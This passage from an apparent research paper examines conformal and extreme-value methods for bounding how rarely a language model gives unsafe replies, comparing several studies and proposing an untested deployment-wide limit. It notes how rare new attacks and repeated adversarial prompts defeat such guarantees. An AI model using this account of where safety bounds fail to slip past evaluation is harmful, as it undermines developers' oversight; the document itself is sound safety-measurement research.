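### Forecasts and conformal limits

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, use conformal methods to predict how many replies a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. For safe prompts this number may be in the millions, too many to sample. They therefore limit the number of replies for each calibration prompt, setting the limit before seeing any replies, and give more weight to the prompts that were less likely to get enough replies.

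The result is a lower bound for each new prompt, such as 200 safe replies, that should hold for 90% of prompts. The guarantee requires independent prompts from one distribution, but the replies to a prompt may depend on each other. It also allows coverage to fall short of the target by an amount that shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the allowed shortfall is at least 14 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees at most about 76% coverage. Reducing the shortfall to 0.1 points would take about 21 million prompts. These are worst-case figures, and actual coverage may be much closer to the target.

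Even exact 90% coverage would leave out one prompt in ten, possibly including all the most dangerous ones. The bound can describe very rare replies to a typical prompt, but it can't describe how the model usually responds when the prompt itself is very rare. Conformal control of CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, has a similar limitation when the worst cases are rarer than any in the calibration set.

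The table compares these methods. The last row is Pasche and colleagues' extrapolation of conformal scores, which would need some changes to work on prompts.

| Method | Main assumptions | Result | If deployment prompts differ from test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal limit | Exchangeable prompts | Guarantee, but no useful limit below α = 1/(n_c+1) | Guarantee fails unless the user can correct for the change |
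| Davidov and colleagues | Independent prompts from one distribution | Guarantee with a chosen confidence, minus a shortfall | Guarantee fails |
| Jones and colleagues | Same distribution, straight tail, representative top scores | Estimate without an error range | Forecast can be far too low |
| Angell and colleagues, for unseen prompts | Same distribution, accurate risk for each prompt | Estimate, limited to risks seen in the test | Estimate can be far too low |
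| Eshra and colleagues | An artificial prompt distribution | Estimate for that distribution | Estimate need not match actual use |
| Extreme conformal limit | Independent prompts, GPD tail, accurate confidence interval | Approximate guarantee | Guarantee fails |

A change in the prompts affects extreme limits more than ordinary ones. If a new kind of attack makes up 0.1% of deployment prompts, it can reduce the coverage of a 90% limit by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it can multiply the miss rate of a one-in-a-million limit by about 1,000. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. In the password experiment, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same mismatch removed most of the error,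 but only because the researchers had samples of the deployment prompts.

### A conformal limit for a million prompts

None of these studies applies extreme conformal prediction to elicitation probabilities. The construction below is based on the proposition by Pasche and colleagues and has not been tested.

The developers would score each calibration prompt by ψ, fit a GPD to the scores above their 95% quantile, and use the upper end of a confidence interval as the limit. They would need independent prompts from the deployment distribution and an accurate elicitation probability for each one. Sampling 100 replies per prompt is not enough, because a prompt with a risk of 0.1% would give no harmful replies in about 90% of such samples, and its estimated score would then be minus infinity.

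One way to cover a new prompt with a miss probability of one in a million is to divide the error budget equally, as in the dam example. That requires a 99.99995% confidence interval for the 99.99995% quantile. With 1,000 prompts and 50 excesses, the upper limit on the elicitation probability would be practically 100%, which is uninformative.

A limit for the whole deployment needs a different division. The developers compute the limit once and use it for all N prompts, so they risk an underestimated quantile only once. Each prompt then has its own chance α₁ of exceeding the true quantile. The probability that any prompt exceeds the limit is therefore at most

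α₂ + Nα₁.

For a million prompts and a total of 5%, they could set α₂ to 2.5% and α₁ to one in 40 million. The confidence interval then needs a level of only 97.5%, but the quantile is the score that one prompt in 40 million exceeds.

In the earlier example, where each factor of ten in rarity adds 0.3 to the score, the true elicitation probability at that quantile is 25%. The table gives approximate upper limits, assuming that the data match the true tail on average.

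| Calibration prompts | Excesses | Limit if ξ = 0 is known | Limit if ξ is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 49% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 32% | about 90% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 27% | about 42% |

If the developers accept the straight line as exact, 1,000 prompts are enough for a limit below 50%. If they estimate ξ, they need close to 100,000 prompts and still have to assume that a GPD describes the scores beyond the threshold. An attacker can defeat either limit by finding one prompt above it and sending that prompt repeatedly, because the deployment prompts are then no longer independent draws from the distribution the developers tested.
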